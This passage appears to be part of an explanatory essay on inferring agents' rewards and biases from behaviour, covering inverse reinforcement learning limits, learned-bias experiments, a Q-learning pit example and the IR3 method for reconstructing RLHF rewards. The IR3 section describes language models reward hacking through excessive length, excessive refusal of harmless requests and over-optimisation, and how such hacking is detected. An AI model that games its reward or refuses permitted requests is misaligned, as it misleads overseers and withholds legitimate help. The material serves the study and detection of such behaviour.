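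This happens because the method cannot detect potential shaping that matches the assumed discount factor γ₁. If the agent's true discount factor is γ₂, that shaping leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). For example, if the two factors differ by 0.01 and Φ is 1,000 at some state, the agent gains or loses 10 points each time it enters that state. The error can be arbitrarily large because Φ has no upper limit.

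Small errors in the observed policy can also cause the method to give wrong results. For example, a very weak preference for A and a very weak preference for B both produce choices close to 50:50, so a limited sample can suggest the wrong preference.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and knowing something about the reward can rule many of them out. For instance, if the agent earns reward for only one particular move, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

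### Learning the bias from examples

An observer could try to learn the agent's decision procedure from data instead of assuming one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids. One type of agent was optimal. The others planned only a few steps ahead, misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed, or overvalued immediate rewards in one of two ways. Each of the six types had a version that always took its highest-rated action and a noisy version.

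The decision procedure was a neural network that took a map and a reward and produced a policy. The researchers could adjust either the network or the reward by gradient descent until the policy matched the agent's behaviour. They did this in two ways:

- With known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 grids where they knew the agent's reward, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 other grids.
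- Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaged over the six steady and six noisy agents, the percentages were:

| Method | Steady agents | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
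| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned procedure, with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned procedure, without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal agent | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the procedure worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. With an optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Their conclusion holds for the steady agents but not for the noisy ones, where the exact planner did far worse because it did not account for noise. An exact planner that did might have beaten both, but the comparison does not include one.

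The results also illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training the network to imitate an optimal agent, the score fell to 2.6%, meaning the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet this pairing of network and rewards predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves on grids with new walls, compared with 62.0% for the version with known rewards.

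### Holding the training reward fixed

Researchers usually know a trained agent's reward and discount factor from the training code. They can also train the agent again with a different scheme, which nobody can do with a person. They can therefore hold the reward fixed and estimate the bias directly.

Suppose a researcher assumes that agents value a gamble at its average minus k times its standard deviation. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. If agents trained with 1% random moves consider this gamble as good as a guaranteed 40, their k is 0.2. If agents trained with 10% random moves consider it as good as a guaranteed 48, their k is 0.04. Both groups had the same reward, so if the difference in k is larger than chance would produce between seeds, the rate of random moves caused it.

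This establishes what caused the behaviour but not what changed inside the agents. More random moves may have corrected their low estimates of the gamble, or may have led them to a different goal. An agent's goal may differ from its training reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, an agent trained on red crosses went on to seek crosses of other colours. Describing it as an agent that values crosses predicts its behaviour better than describing it as one that seeks red crosses and makes errors.

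Further choice probes can separate some of these explanations. An agent that is cautious only because it underestimates the value of one risky route may not be cautious on an unfamiliar one, whereas an agent with a general dislike of variable rewards should be cautious there too. Choice probes can't separate explanations that predict the same choice everywhere.

### Two agents in the same pit

Knowing the reward also lets a researcher check whether the agent is pursuing it well. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example from a teaching tool in which a Q-learning agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a goal worth 10 points in the opposite corner. Each ordinary step loses 0.1 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Entering either of two pits ends the episode and normally loses 10 points, but students can change this penalty to a positive reward.

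The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit is four. If the final step pays R, a route of n steps is worth

0.95ⁿ⁻¹ R − 0.1 ( 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻² )

| Reward for the pit | Value of the pit route | Value of the goal route | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to the pit | Go to a pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

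The two routes are equally good when the reward for the pit is 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent does what the reward specifies, and the fault is in the reward. With a reward of 5, the agent is poorly trained because it kept falling into the nearby pits, which ended the episode before it could learn about the goal. Jueng admits to first mistaking this for reward hacking.

An observer who saw only the behaviour and assumed the agent was optimal would infer that the pit's reward is at least 7.774 in both cases. Jueng separated the cases with value iteration, which finds the best policy for the written reward by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Changing the scheme should also separate them. With more random moves and longer training, the agent with the reward of 5 should eventually find the goal, while the other should keep choosing the pit.

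Most environments are too large for an exact calculation, but a researcher can look for a policy that gets more of the same reward. Finding one proves that the agent is suboptimal, though a failed search is only weak evidence that the agent is optimal. Even an exact calculation shows only whether the behaviour maximises the reward. An agent that goes to the pit when the pit gives a reward of 20 may have learned to value pits, or to take the nearest exit from any grid.

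### Reconstructing a language model's reward

The reward is harder to inspect when it comes from a neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model trains to get high scores from it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to reconstruct this reward from samples of the language model's answers before and after training, without access to the reward model.

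Their method assumes that training balanced reward against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one, the best policy for a prompt x satisfies

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward therefore depends on how much more likely training made each answer:

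R(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network to score answers. The network receives one answer from the trained model and several from the original model, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. If it gives that answer a score of 2 and three others a score of 0, it assigns a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 71%, to that answer being the trained model's. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.

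A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits each score into contributions from many separate features. The method then takes a small set of answers known to exploit the reward model and flags any feature whose contribution to the score on these answers is more than two standard deviations above its average.

Tests of the method covered three kinds of reward hacking: excessive length, excessive refusal of harmless requests and a synthetic case of over-optimisation. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original trained models. More than 90% of the answers that the flagged features identified as hacked really were hacked.

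An even win rate, like an equal return, doesn't establish Beigi and colleagues' claim that the new models are functionally indistinguishable from the originals. The method also depends on known examples of hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody has noticed.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they aim only for one that explains how training changed the model. Such a reward is enough to find features to correct, but it doesn't separate a bias from a goal, because the formula attributes every change in the model's answers to the reward. If the training algorithm favoured long wrong answers, as GRPO does, the reconstructed reward would appear to favour them too. Habits that training left unchanged would not appear in it.

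Reconstructing rewards could still help isolate a scheme's bias if researchers trained several copies of the same model on the same reward under each of two schemes. Because the true reward was the same, consistent differences between the two sets of reconstructed rewards would suggest that the schemes had left different biases.
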